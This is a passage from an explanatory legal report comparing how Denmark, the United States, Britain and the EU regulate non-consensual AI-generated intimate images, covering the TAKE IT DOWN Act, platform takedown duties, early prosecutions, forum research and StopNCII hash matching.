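Most developers would also escape liability. The bill targets tools that are designed or marketed to imitate "a specifically identified individual or individuals", or that have little other commercial use. That describes a person-specific adapter almost exactly, but probably not a general image model or an undressing app, which works on anyone's photograph. The bill also protects developers from liability for replicas that other people publish, unless the developer's product is one of the targeted tools.

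### Denmark's proposal

Denmark's proposed change to its Copyright Act works more like a consent rule than ordinary copyright, though news reports often describe it as giving people copyright in their own faces. The Danish Ministry of Culture announced a cross-party agreement to protect the general public and performers. The intellectual property firm Dennemeyer explains that a new section 73a would stop people from publicly sharing realistic digital imitations of someone's appearance or voice without consent. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, the imitation must be realistic enough to risk confusion with the real person.

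The draft would cover all three example images because it doesn't depend on nudity, fame or profit. It also protects foreigners. But Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes* explains that the remedies are civil and the injured person has to bring the case, which is a practical weakness. Until she knew who had posted the image, she would have to rely on the platform. The European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026) notes that people could report an unauthorised imitation to platforms as illegal content.

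Denmark has missed its target dates of 31 March and 1 July 2026 for a law against deepfakes. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reported a new bill on 8 October. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, hopes it can take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Someone once turned a picture of her into a video without her consent. The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026) reported that the bill still needed parliament's approval in October.

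Danish law would also apply only in Denmark. Large platforms would only have to block the content there, so people elsewhere could still see it unless other countries adopted similar rules (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles* reports that Cyprus's parliament has already done so, adding a right against deepfake imitations to the country's copyright law in March 2026.

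### Property or dignity

A property right suits performers because they already earn money from their faces and voices. An actor can license a digital replica for one film and sue a studio that uses it in another, and the actor's children can inherit the right. In the United States, treating this right as property makes it easier to argue that Section 230's exception for intellectual property applies.

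If others can own a person's right of publicity, they may end up controlling that person's identity. In *The Right of Publicity* (2018), the legal scholar Jennifer Rothman criticises the shift from a personal right to one that others can own. *Haelan* and *CCBill* support her concern, since companies had acquired the rights in both cases. A young actor who needs work would find it hard to refuse a contract that signs away broad rights.

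NO FAKES includes provisions to limit this danger. Nobody could sell the right outright during their lifetime, and creditors couldn't seize it. A licence could last at most 10 years and would have to be in writing, signed and reasonably specific about the intended uses. A child's licence could last at most five years, would need a court's approval and would end when the child turned 18. But an adult could grant an exclusive licence without a lawyer. A studio could also keep using an authorised replica after the licence ended if it followed the original terms, and union agreements would be exempt from the limits.

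Someone who wants a fabricated nude of herself removed needs a claim that doesn't depend on the commercial value of her likeness and that she can't accidentally sign away in an app's terms of service. A right to license her likeness doesn't help her. Privacy or dignity is a better basis for her claim, because the wrong is that someone made the image without her consent, even if nobody profited from it. That basis would also explain why a man who never publishes the image may still have wronged her, which is hard to explain under a law about markets.

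New York's 2020 law combines both approaches. Alongside the heirs' right in a performer's replica, it lets a living person sue someone who publishes a sexually explicit digital work that appears to show them, whether or not they are famous. Its wording refers to an "audiovisual work", which may leave out a still picture, and it wouldn't cover the humiliating scene. Still, separate rights seem the better design. Performers can have something to license, while everyone keeps a personal claim that nobody can buy. (The proposed federal DEFIANCE Act would create such a claim for sexual fakes.)

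The difference also matters after death. Under NO FAKES, a private woman's family would have 10 years of protection and could extend it only by showing recent authorised public use of her likeness. A film star's estate could more easily keep renewing for up to 70 years. Denmark's 50-year term would apply to everyone. The NO FAKES renewal rule makes sense for a valuable brand, but it is hard to justify if the purpose is to protect the dead and their families from degrading videos, as Martin Luther King Jr.'s family wanted when Sora users depicted him.

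### The free-speech objection

Critics worry that a broad right over realistic images would let powerful people suppress criticism. A politician could send a notice about a satirical video, and a platform facing large damages would have good reason to remove the video without checking whether it was lawful. In his *White* dissent, Judge Alex Kozinski warned that protecting every reminder of a celebrity would leave too little for other people to create with. Some senators raised First Amendment concerns about NO FAKES in June but expected to resolve them before a full Senate vote, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*.

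Supporters reply that the bill excludes news, commentary, satire and parody, and that it makes people who send false notices liable for at least $25,000 in damages. Senator Blackburn's office, in *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, also presents the 2026 version's new counter-notice procedure as a protection for free speech. This procedure lets the person who posted a video object to its removal. A website that decides to restore the video must wait at least 14 days after receiving the objection.

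These protections are weaker than they look. Fourteen days is too long for a joke about this week's debate or a video posted just before an election. The poster must also give their contact details and sign the objection in front of a notary, so a satirist could not object anonymously. The clerk who orders a website to identify a poster would check the paperwork but not whether the video was lawful satire. Labelling a realistic video as AI-generated wouldn't be a defence by itself, even though a label prevents the confusion that supporters worry about.

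Supreme Court precedent gives strong reason to protect such satire. In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), the Court unanimously protected a magazine's crude parody that depicted the preacher Jerry Falwell in a drunken sexual encounter with his mother, because readers couldn't reasonably take it as fact. The ruling makes it hard to punish an obvious joke about a public figure merely because it is cruel, but gives less protection to a fake that viewers believe.

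The objection is much weaker for the three example images, because the woman in them has no public role. NO FAKES also removes its exceptions for satire and news when a replica shows sexually explicit conduct. But the federal definition it uses covers sexual acts and the "lascivious exhibition" of certain body parts, so it may not cover a simple nude. The maker could then claim that the nude was satire, though a nude of an unknown woman has no obvious satirical target.

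Lawmakers could reduce the risk to speech by treating public and private people differently. A politician might have to show that a realistic fake was deceptive or sexual, while a private person would need to show only that it was realistic and that she hadn't agreed to it. Courts already require public figures to prove more than private people in defamation cases. Some people would still be hard to classify, such as a local official or a teenager whose video has gone viral, but politicians would find it harder to use a law meant for victims against their critics.

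## The US TAKE IT DOWN Act

Under the right of publicity, a private woman has to find and sue whoever posted a picture of her. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which the U.S. Congress passed with support from both parties, instead makes publishing intimate images without consent a federal crime and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Congressional Research Service explains that the criminal ban took effect when President Trump signed the Act on 19 May 2025. Platforms had another year to set up a process for requests.

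### What counts as a crime

The Act has separate offences for authentic and fabricated pictures. It defines a fabricated picture, or *digital forgery*, as an intimate picture of an identifiable person, made or altered with software, that a reasonable person viewing it as a whole could not tell from an authentic one. The software need not involve AI, so a convincing Photoshop edit also counts. A birthmark alone can make the person identifiable.

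To convict someone over a digital forgery of an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly published it online and that:

- the person depicted did not consent to its publication
- she had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting
- what it shows is not a matter of public concern
- the defendant meant to cause harm, or the publication did cause harm, whether psychological, financial or reputational

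Under the last condition, if posting the picture harmed the woman, the man who posted it can't defend himself by saying he only meant to impress his friends. Consent to making a picture also doesn't count as consent to publishing it.

For a picture of someone under 18, prosecutors don't have to prove harm or lack of consent, but they must prove that the defendant intended either to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. The offence excludes pictures that already count as child pornography, which older laws punish more heavily, so it mainly applies to nude pictures of children that those laws don't cover.

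| Offence | Maximum prison term, adult depicted | Maximum prison term, minor depicted |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing an authentic or fabricated image | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish an authentic image | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a fabricated image | 18 months | 30 months |

Congress treated publishing a fake picture as seriously as publishing a real one, but it didn't treat threats to publish them equally. The threat offence doesn't seem to require that the picture exists, which should help victims of extortionists who only claim to have one. After a conviction for publishing, the court must also order the offender to compensate the victim and give up any profits.

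### The three example images

The Act takes its definition of an intimate picture from a 2022 federal law. The definition includes pictures of uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus, or female nipples, certain pictures of sexual fluids, and pictures of sexually explicit conduct.

Posting the fabricated nude would normally be a crime. The woman in it has no public role and never exposed herself, and she could probably show some harm. The defendant's best argument would be that the picture didn't look authentic because it had visible flaws or an "AI-generated" label printed across it. It is unclear how courts would treat a label, since it makes the picture less deceptive but does little to reduce the humiliation.

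The bikini edit falls outside the Act because the bikini covers everything on the list, however sexual the pose. Many of the pictures that Grok made in early 2026 also fall outside it. The humiliating scene is outside the Act because nothing in it is sexual.

The Act doesn't prohibit making an AI-generated nude of a real person without their consent, or keeping it on a phone. Its criminal offences cover publishing and threatening to publish, and the duty on platforms applies only to published images. The Act doesn't define "publish", so courts may have to decide whether sending the image to one friend counts. In Britain, making such an image is itself a crime.

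A similar American law might face a constitutional challenge. Cole (2026) reports in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that in August 2026 a federal appeals panel found that the First Amendment protects possessing AI-generated child sexual abuse material at home if it depicts no real child. Courts may treat pictures of real people differently, since that ruling depended on the material showing no real person.

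### The 48-hour duty

The platform duty covers websites and apps that serve the public and mainly host what users post. It also covers any site that regularly publishes or hosts non-consensual intimate images as part of its business. Email and internet access providers are exempt, as are most sites whose operators choose the content, such as a newspaper site with a comments section.

A valid request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the picture, and a short statement that the person depicted believes in good faith that the picture is not consensual. Someone she authorises can send the request for her. She doesn't have to identify the person who posted the picture, go to court or own the copyright.

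The platform must then remove the picture as soon as possible, and within 48 hours. It must also make reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies", which it can find by hash matching. A cropped version is not identical, and the Act doesn't expressly require platforms to block later uploads. The woman may therefore have to send a new request for each altered copy, and a separate one to every other site. If someone posts all three example images together, the platform has to remove only the nude.

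A victim can't sue a platform under the Act for ignoring a removal request. Only the FTC can enforce the removal duty, and it can seek up to $53,088 per violation. The FTC (2026) began enforcing it on 19 May and opened a website for complaints. The week before, its chairman wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline.

On 20 May the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer undressing tools, because the companies appeared to have no process for removal requests. The letters, whose template the FTC published, are not formal findings that anyone broke the law.

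The Act's removal duty is poorly suited to companies that run undressing sites. Such a company could argue that it neither runs a forum nor publishes anything, because its customers download their pictures privately. The FTC could answer that the Act also covers sites that "make available" such images. But even if the FTC is right, a company could add a form for removal requests and keep generating fake nude images of real people.

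In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) advised people what to do if a platform had not acted within 48 hours. No fine under the Act appears to have followed so far.

### The first prosecutions

James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, was the first person convicted under the Act. Between December 2024 and June 2025 he harassed at least six women with real and AI-generated nude pictures of them, according to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes*. He sent fabricated sexual videos of one woman to her colleagues. He also demanded nude photographs from the women's mothers, threatening to circulate explicit images of their daughters if they refused.

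Strahler pleaded guilty on 7 April 2026 to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking and producing obscene material showing child sexual abuse. In September a court sentenced him to 15 years in prison. The Act allows at most two years for publishing a forgery of an adult, so his sentence is not a typical penalty under it. Most of his harassment also took place before the Act became law, since he was arrested only weeks after Trump signed it.

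Peter Beck, who reports on federal court cases for Court Watch, writes that one of the women told Strahler about the anonymous messages, and that Strahler, who was sending them, comforted her. Police questioned him two days after she reported the messages, and he admitted sending them. After his release he started again, despite a protection order.

On 20 May 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against two more men. According to the Justice Department's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*, a 51-year-old from New Jersey had posted at least 360 albums showing about 90 women in the year since the Act took effect. A 20-year-old from Texas had allegedly posted about 113 albums showing some 50 women, including several who were not public figures. Beck reports that one of the Texas man's albums started from graduation pictures in a high school yearbook.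 These are allegations, and each man faces up to two years in prison if convicted.

In June, the US government seized two web domains that had published hundreds of thousands of sexual fakes, mostly of famous women. The Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* calls this the first domain seizure under the Act. Italian police had alerted the Americans, who passed evidence to France, and French police arrested a man in Nice on 10 June. A judge only had to find probable cause to approve the seizure, so prosecutors could stop the site without first convicting its owner. But seizing a domain doesn't delete the copies that users have saved.

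By mid-July, Beck knew of only three defendants charged under the Act. All three were accused of harming many people or had continued after police intervened. He doubts that the Act will work as well against a former boyfriend or classmate who makes a few pictures of one woman. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) reports experts' warnings that such cases are getting harder to prosecute. Federal prosecutors can take only a small share of cases and have good reason to start with the worst. For most victims, the requirement that platforms remove images within 48 hours probably matters more than the criminal offense.

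### Whether platforms act on reports

The best evidence on whether reporting an image gets it removed is still a 2024 audit of X, which predates the Act. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Qiwei and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nude images, then reported half as non-consensual nudity and half as copyright violations. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of the other 25 in more than three weeks.

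The pictures were of the same kind, so the legal force behind each type of report most likely explains the different results. A platform that ignores a valid copyright notice can be liable for the infringement, whereas X's nudity rule was only its own policy. The Act now gives nudity reports legal force too. The audit was small and covered only X, so it can't show how other companies behaved. Repeating it would test the 48-hour duty most directly, but nobody appears to have published such a test since May 2026.

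Large companies with American offices are also the easiest to regulate. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro looked at how three sites that host synthetic intimate images handled removal requests before the duty began. One offered no way to request removal, and its registration and hosting records pointed to Belize. Another seemed to generally comply with requests. The third, 4chan, explained how to send a request under the Act, but its posts disappear within days, often before the site could process a request. Other users may have saved the picture by then.

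### Activity on three forums

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also tested whether the Act reduced the sharing of synthetic intimate images on those three sites. They counted posts each week for 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 28 April 2025, and MrDeepFakes shut about a week later, so the researchers treated the two events as one.

To estimate what would have happened without them, the researchers used a method called synthetic control. For each category that contained fakes or AI images, they took a weighted average of other pornographic categories on the same site, with weights chosen so that the average closely followed the category's activity before the vote. After the vote, the average served as a prediction. If the Act had deterred people, the number of posts should have fallen below that prediction.

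The researchers then repeated the calculation for each ordinary category, as if the law had targeted it. If many of these categories also differed sharply from their predicted values, the result for the fakes could easily be due to chance.

| Site and category | Average difference from the prediction, posts per week | Size of the break, ranked among the categories tested |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, fakes and AI | +737 | 1st of 27 |
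| Site B, AI-generated | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Site B, fakes | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Site B, celebrities | −65 | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

Three of the five categories rose well above the prediction, and the other two showed no clear change. The 4chan result is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because an unaffected category would rank first of ten by chance one time in ten. It still matters because, in a random sample of 1,000 opening posts that the researchers read from the board, 86.1% asked for synthetic intimate images. Most seemed to concern private people, such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates.

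Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events moved activity to other sites without reducing it. Earlier cases make this plausible. MrDeepFakes opened a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in 2018. That year, Congress also passed laws against online sex trafficking, and two large sites for sex advertisements closed. Within months, foreign sites had more advertisements and visitors.

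There is fairly good evidence that activity didn't fall on these sites, but much weaker evidence that the two events caused the increase. AI image and video tools were improving quickly in 2025, which would have increased posts in the AI categories even without a new law. The ordinary pornographic categories used for the prediction would not have shown that growth.

MrDeepFakes also seems too small to explain the increase. The researchers cite 48,734 posts over its seven-year life, an average of about 134 a week. Site A alone gained more than five times as many. The gap is large, although MrDeepFakes was probably busier at the end than its average suggests, and a post on one site may not be equivalent to a post on another.

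The two events may also have had opposite effects. Closing a popular site sends its users to other sites, while a new criminal law should discourage some of them. A rise on the remaining sites could therefore hide a modest deterrent effect, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects.

The timing causes further problems because posts on Site A began to diverge from the prediction in mid-March, about six weeks before the vote. The researchers suggest that users may have anticipated the Act or reacted to Britain's Online Safety Act, which had a deadline for platforms that month. 4chan was offline for 11 days in April and came back three days before the vote, so its users were still returning when the period after the vote began. On Site B, users apply the "AI-generated" tag to invented people as well as real ones, so the extra 103 posts a week are not all synthetic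 intimate images.

The data end in September 2025, before the first conviction and almost eight months before the platform duty began. The study therefore tests whether people stopped when Congress announced a penalty that nobody had seen applied yet. It doesn't measure whether prosecutions or the 48-hour duty have had any effect since.

### False requests and over-removal

The Act's removal rules for platforms have drawn more criticism than its criminal provisions. In *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, the law professor Jess Miers (2025) accepts that the abuse is serious but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, an American organisation that supports victims and had long campaigned to make the abuse a federal crime, also objected to the removal rules because people could misuse them.

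Their concern starts with the law's text, which requires prosecutors to prove that a fake looks authentic, caused or was meant to cause harm, and is not a matter of public concern. A removal request requires none of this. In July 2025, the satirical cartoon *South Park* showed a realistic AI-made video of Trump naked in a desert. Posting a clip would probably not be a crime, because mocking a president is a matter of public concern. But if Trump asked a video site to remove the clip, the site would apparently have to do so within 48 hours. He had told Congress in March 2025 that he planned to use the law for himself.

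As with the NO FAKES bill, platforms would have little reason to refuse a doubtful request, especially since the Act protects them from liability if they remove a lawful picture in good faith. Unlike copyright law, the Act gives the person who posted the picture no formal way to object and sets no penalty for false requests. Someone could get an adult performer's lawful work removed by falsely claiming to be the person in it. Large numbers of false requests could also slow the handling of real ones.

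Supporters can reply that the duty covers only intimate pictures, so it doesn't entitle a politician to have an embarrassing speech or a non-intimate fake removed. The person making the request has to sign it and give contact details, which should discourage some false claims. The Act penalises only a failure to "reasonably comply", so a platform that rejects an obviously false request has a defence. Delay also harms victims, because other people can save and repost the picture while a company investigates.

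The 48-hour limit seems justified, but the lack of any way to correct mistakes does not. Copying copyright law's procedure for objecting to a removal would be risky, because an abuser could use it to get the nude put back online. It would be safer to keep the picture down while staff review the objection, and to penalise people who knowingly send false removal requests. It is unknown how often platforms remove lawful pictures, and the Act doesn't require them to publish the number of requests they receive or refuse.

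### A right to sue, and the state laws

The Act gives victims no claim for damages against the person who made or posted a picture. They get compensation only if prosecutors take the case and win. The DEFIANCE Act, a separate federal bill, would let them sue. The version the Senate passed in 2024 would have covered anyone who knowingly shared a sexual fake or made one intending to share it. A victim could have claimed $150,000 without proving exact losses, or $250,000 if the case was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment.

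That would be far more than a private woman could usually expect under the right of publicity, and it might persuade a lawyer to take her case. She would still have to find the person responsible, and a teenage classmate probably couldn't pay $150,000. Like the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the bill wouldn't cover the bikini edit or the humiliating scene.

The House did not pass the 2024 DEFIANCE Act. The Senate passed a new version in January 2026, during the outcry over Grok. In a review presented in November, Ding and colleagues still describe the TAKE IT DOWN Act as the only federal law aimed at AI-generated intimate images. Like NO FAKES, the new DEFIANCE bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

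Until then, whether a victim has any further protection depends on where she lives. Ding and colleagues reviewed 63 laws from 44 states. Most of these laws target individuals who make, request or share the images. Several punish anyone who "creates" an image but leave unclear whether that could include the company whose model generated it.

The five laws that address technology companies also differ widely. California requires social media platforms to give users an accessible way to report such images. New York lets a victim ask a court to order a website to remove them permanently, which takes longer than a request under the federal Act but doesn't depend on the FTC. Tennessee and Arkansas target the tools used to make the images. Tennessee's law depends on what the software was designed to do, so it could apply before anyone has used the software. Arkansas's law applies only after someone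 has used a company's generator to make a deepfake.

The fifth law, in Texas, makes it a crime to create an intimate deepfake without consent, but exempts developers of publicly available AI software. A man in Texas who made the fabricated nude and never showed it to anyone could therefore face prosecution. Cole notes that Ohio, where Strahler lived, has no state law that specifically addresses deepfakes.

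## British law: making the image is a crime

Since 6 February 2026, it has been a crime in England and Wales to use AI to make a nude image of another adult without their consent, even if the maker never shows it to anyone. American federal law does not prohibit making such an image if it is kept private. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own criminal law, but the duties on online platforms apply across the United Kingdom.

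### Sharing, making and asking

The Online Safety Act 2023 added the sharing offences to the Sexual Offences Act 2003, and they took effect on 31 January 2024. The basic offence is to intentionally share a photograph or film that "shows, or appears to show" someone in an intimate state, without their consent and without reasonably believing that they consent. The words "appears to show" cover fabricated pictures. Prosecutors don't have to prove harm or a bad motive, but if they prove certain motives, the maximum sentence rises from six months to two years.

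The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* made it an offence to create such a picture of an adult or to request one. (Older laws deal with sexual images of children.) The government had planned to put these offences in its Crime and Policing Bill but moved them to the data bill so they would pass sooner, according to Solicitors Journal's *Deepfakes and the criminal law*. They then didn't take effect for months. On 15 January 2026, during the outcry over Grok, the justice minister Alex Davies-Jones signed the order bringing them into force, as she told a parliamentary committee in *Commencement of offences relating to the creation of deepfake intimate images* (2026). The creation offence therefore doesn't cover the pictures people made with Grok that January.

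| Offence | In force since | What prosecutors must prove about intention or belief | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing | 31 January 2024 | He meant to share it and did not reasonably believe she consented | 6 months |
| Sharing to cause alarm, distress or humiliation | 31 January 2024 | He meant to share it and to have that effect | 2 years |
| Sharing for sexual gratification | 31 January 2024 | He had that purpose and did not reasonably believe she consented | 2 years |
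| Threatening to share | 31 January 2024 | He meant to cause fear that he would do it, or was reckless about this | 2 years |
| Creating | 6 February 2026 | He meant to create it and did not reasonably believe she consented | 6 months |
| Requesting | 6 February 2026 | He meant to request it and did not reasonably believe she consented | 6 months |
| Making or supplying a tool | 29 June 2026 | No particular intention: the test is what a reasonable person would think the tool is for | 3 years |

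Someone accused of basic sharing, creating or requesting has a defence if they can prove a "reasonable excuse". The 2025 Act doesn't define the term, but by February 2028 ministers must publish a review of how the defence works for creating and requesting. Whether a belief in consent is reasonable depends partly on what the accused did to find out, and ticking a box on an undressing site to say that the person pictured agreed would hardly count.

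The request offence covers a message to one person, a post that anyone can answer, and acceptance of somebody else's offer. It applies even if nobody makes the picture, and wherever in the world the recipient is. It is less clear whether it covers a request to a chatbot, because the Act refers to requests made to "persons". A public request to Grok on X should count, since other people can see it. If the request is private, prosecutors could instead argue that the user created the picture, with the chatbot as a tool like Photoshop.

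### The three example images

All these offences use the definition of an intimate state in the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*. It includes sexual acts, anything else a reasonable person would consider sexual, using the toilet, and exposed genitals, buttocks or breasts. These body parts count as exposed even if they are covered only by underwear, visible through wet or transparent clothing, or hidden behind a hand or a small black bar. The definition excludes anything "of a kind ordinarily seen in public", except breastfeeding, which it still covers.

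The fabricated nude is plainly covered. The bikini edit probably isn't. Clare McGlynn, a law professor who has helped to draft legislation on deepfakes, warned in Big Issue's *Grok is flooding X with sexualised images* that the definition covers underwear and nudity but not bikinis. The statute never mentions swimwear, and people ordinarily see bikinis in public. A prosecutor could reply that a very small bikini leaves part of the breasts or buttocks exposed, and that nobody ordinarily sees one in an office, if that is where the original photograph was taken. Small changes to the edit could therefore decide the case:

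| What the edited picture shows | Is it an intimate image? |
|---|---|
| The woman in lingerie | Yes, because only underwear covers her |
| The woman in an opaque bikini, in an ordinary pose | Probably not |
| The woman in a wet or see-through bikini | Yes, if her breasts, buttocks or genitals show through |
| The woman in a bikini, doing something sexual | Yes, if a reasonable person would consider it sexual |
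| The woman fully dressed, vomiting in a gutter | No |
| The woman urinating in a gutter | Probably |

The line between lingerie and a bikini is hard to defend for fake pictures, because both may show the same amount of skin and the woman pictured chose to wear neither. The exception for things seen in public makes more sense for real photographs, since without it sharing a beach snapshot could be a crime.

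### Should an unshared picture be a crime?

The main argument for the creation offence is that a woman should decide whether anyone makes a sexual picture of her. On this view, a man who makes one without her consent wrongs her even if she never finds out. English voyeurism law likewise already makes it a crime for a man to secretly film a woman undressing, even if he never shows anyone the film.

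The picture may also not stay private. Someone could steal the man's phone, or he could post the picture after a quarrel. Baroness Owen, who had campaigned for these laws, told the House of Lords about a survivor called Daria, whose abuser kept his images of her after his conviction. "I remain at his mercy," Daria said, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026).

One objection to this compares making the image to having a private fantasy, a comparison Carl Öhman discusses. Nobody proposes to prosecute a man for imagining a colleague naked, and the offence wouldn't apply if he drew her in pencil, because it covers only pictures that look like a photograph or film. If he makes a realistic picture, looks at it alone and deletes it, she may suffer no harm she could ever notice. A criminal record seems a heavy penalty for that, especially for a curious 18-year-old.

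The usual reply is that a picture, unlike a thought, can be leaked. That reply is strong if the man uploaded her photograph to an undressing site, since a company he knows nothing about may now have both pictures. It is much weaker if he used an open-weight model on his own computer and deleted the result. The case for punishing him then rests on her right to decide whether such an image is made. The comparison with voyeurism only partly supports that case, because a hidden camera reveals her actual body.

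If Parliament had limited the offence to people who meant to share the picture, prosecutors would have had to prove that intent, and a man with a folder of fabricated nudes of forty colleagues could have said that they were only for himself. A broad offence with a low maximum sentence seems better, provided that prosecutors leave the most trivial cases alone.

Elon Musk called the British outcry over Grok an "excuse for censorship". The barristers' chambers 3PB responds in *Grok around and find out* that freedom of expression has never been unconditional. The free-speech objection has little force when the maker hasn't shared the picture, because he isn't saying anything to anyone, and he would do better to argue that the law invades his privacy.

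### Finding and prosecuting the maker

Police will rarely hear about a picture that its maker keeps to himself. A girlfriend might see it on his phone, or officers might find it while investigating something else. An undressing service may have records of his payment and upload. A public request is easier to prove because the post is itself evidence of the crime, but police still have to identify who wrote it. The law firm DLA Piper calls enforcement in an anonymous digital world "the real test" in *How the law is catching up with AI 'deepfakes'* (2026).

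Because such images may surface late, prosecutors have up to three years to charge someone with creating or requesting one, but they must act within six months of having enough evidence. As of July 2026, they still had only the usual six months from the offence to charge someone with the basic sharing offence, because the amendment extending that limit had not taken effect.

The available prosecution figures predate the creation offence, so they don't show how prosecutors are using the new offences. The journalist Shanti Das found that magistrates' courts in England and Wales dealt with 98 prosecuted offences of image-based abuse in about six months before February 2025. Baroness Owen told the Lords that only three led to an order depriving the offender of property such as the device holding the images.

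Parliament has since approved image deletion orders, which would require an offender to destroy the pictures, including copies stored online. A court that didn't make an order would have to give reasons. An offender who disobeyed one could get up to five years in prison, ten times the maximum for making the picture. The orders were not yet in force in August 2026.

### The ban on undressing tools

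The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply something "for use as a generator" of fabricated intimate images. The ministers' *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) explains that the ban covers apps, websites, AI models and bots, even if customers use them with consent. A supplier has a defence if it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent use without consent. Directors who agreed to the crime are liable along with their company.

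A site that advertises undressing clearly fits the offence. A person-specific adapter that its maker promotes for sexual pictures probably does too, since the Act includes "information in electronic form". A general image editor is harder to classify. Its developer could argue that people mostly use it for other things, but that argument is weaker if the company knows that thousands of users are undressing women with it and changes nothing. As in Arkansas, the developer of an open-weight model would have to point to precautions it took before release.

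Possessing such a tool is not a crime under this ban, and using it falls under the creation offence. A hosting company is not liable if it didn't know a customer had stored the tool and removes it promptly after finding out. The ban applies to British citizens and companies abroad, so it could apply to the busy undressing service that ISD traced to registrations in England and Belize, but many other services have foreign or unknown owners.

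### What platforms have to do

Since 29 June 2026, social networks and search engines have also had to run systems designed to remove a reported intimate image within 48 hours. The duty covers copies the company identifies as "substantially the same", whereas the American Act refers to identical ones. The British duty applies only to content that breaks the sharing law, so the doubt about bikinis applies here too. A company may refuse a report if it considers that the picture isn't intimate or that the person reporting it is neither the woman shown nor acting for her.

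Ofcom, which is separately investigating X, wants platforms to find known images without waiting for a report. In May it recommended hash matching in its *Statement* (2026) on detecting intimate image abuse. On 9 September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had until 30 September to introduce hash matching or show that they had an equally effective alternative. Companies that breach their legal duties risk the same fines as X.

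By 26 October, Ofcom had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into the providers of two unnamed pornography sites, according to its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). Several services were adopting StopNCII, the matching system Ofcom recommends. Several others had blocked visitors from Britain, which leaves the pictures visible elsewhere.

### How StopNCII matches pictures

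StopNCII is run by SWGfL, the organisation behind Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline. It works like this:

1. The woman selects the picture on her own phone or computer. Software there turns it into a short code, called a hash, and the picture never leaves her device.
2. StopNCII stores the code and shares it with the companies that take part.
3. When someone uploads a picture to one of these companies, the company computes its code and counts how many digits differ from each code on the list.
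4. If the number is within a set tolerance, the company treats the picture as a match and decides whether it is illegal.

A simplified example shows why the method can catch altered copies. Suppose the software shrinks a picture to an eight-by-eight grid of grey squares and writes 1 for each square that is brighter than average and 0 for each of the others, giving a 64-digit code. Saving the picture as a smaller file might change three digits, while an unrelated picture might differ in about 32. If the software counts codes that differ by up to eight digits as a match, it matches the smaller file but not the unrelated picture. Real systems are more elaborate, but a wider tolerance still catches more of the heavily edited copies and wrongly flags more unrelated pictures.

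The code describes the pattern of one picture, not the person in it. Another nude generated from the same photograph might match by luck if the man keeps the same pose and background. If he changes them, the new picture will probably have a very different code, and she would have to register it separately. She also can't register a picture she doesn't have a copy of.

Baroness Owen objected that people may have to report a picture again even after it is registered, because companies can keep their own lists without sharing them. She wanted a compulsory national register and a quick way to make internet providers block sites that refuse to cooperate. She said the Revenge Porn Helpline gets about 90% of the content it reports removed, and the remaining 10% is on such sites. The government doubted that a register needed its own law, but the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* includes provisions on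 reporting and registering intimate images.

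## The European Union's ban on AI systems that undress people

The European Union's ban on AI systems that make intimate images of real people without their consent began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban is part of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, which already prohibited a few practices, such as social scoring. The ban deals mainly with suppliers and its penalties are fines, whereas British criminal law targets both the people who make the images and those who supply the tools.

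Lawmakers added the ban to a package meant to make the AI Act easier to comply with. The package also postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later. The European Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57 (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The final text is *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026).

### What the material has to show

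The main provision, Article 5(1)(ba), covers images, video, audio and similar material that meets four conditions.

The material must be realistic. The regulation's introductory recitals, which explain the law but don't bind courts, define this as showing the person's face, voice or body in a way that is credible in real life. The setting doesn't have to be believable, so a photorealistic nude of a woman on the moon would count, but cartoons and physically impossible bodies would not. An "AI-generated" label would probably be a weaker defence than under the American TAKE IT DOWN Act, because the test is how the body looks, not whether viewers believe the picture.

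The material must also depict an identifiable person, so the ban does not cover nudes of invented adults. It must show the person's intimate parts or show the person engaged in sexually explicit activity. The recitals list the intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae.

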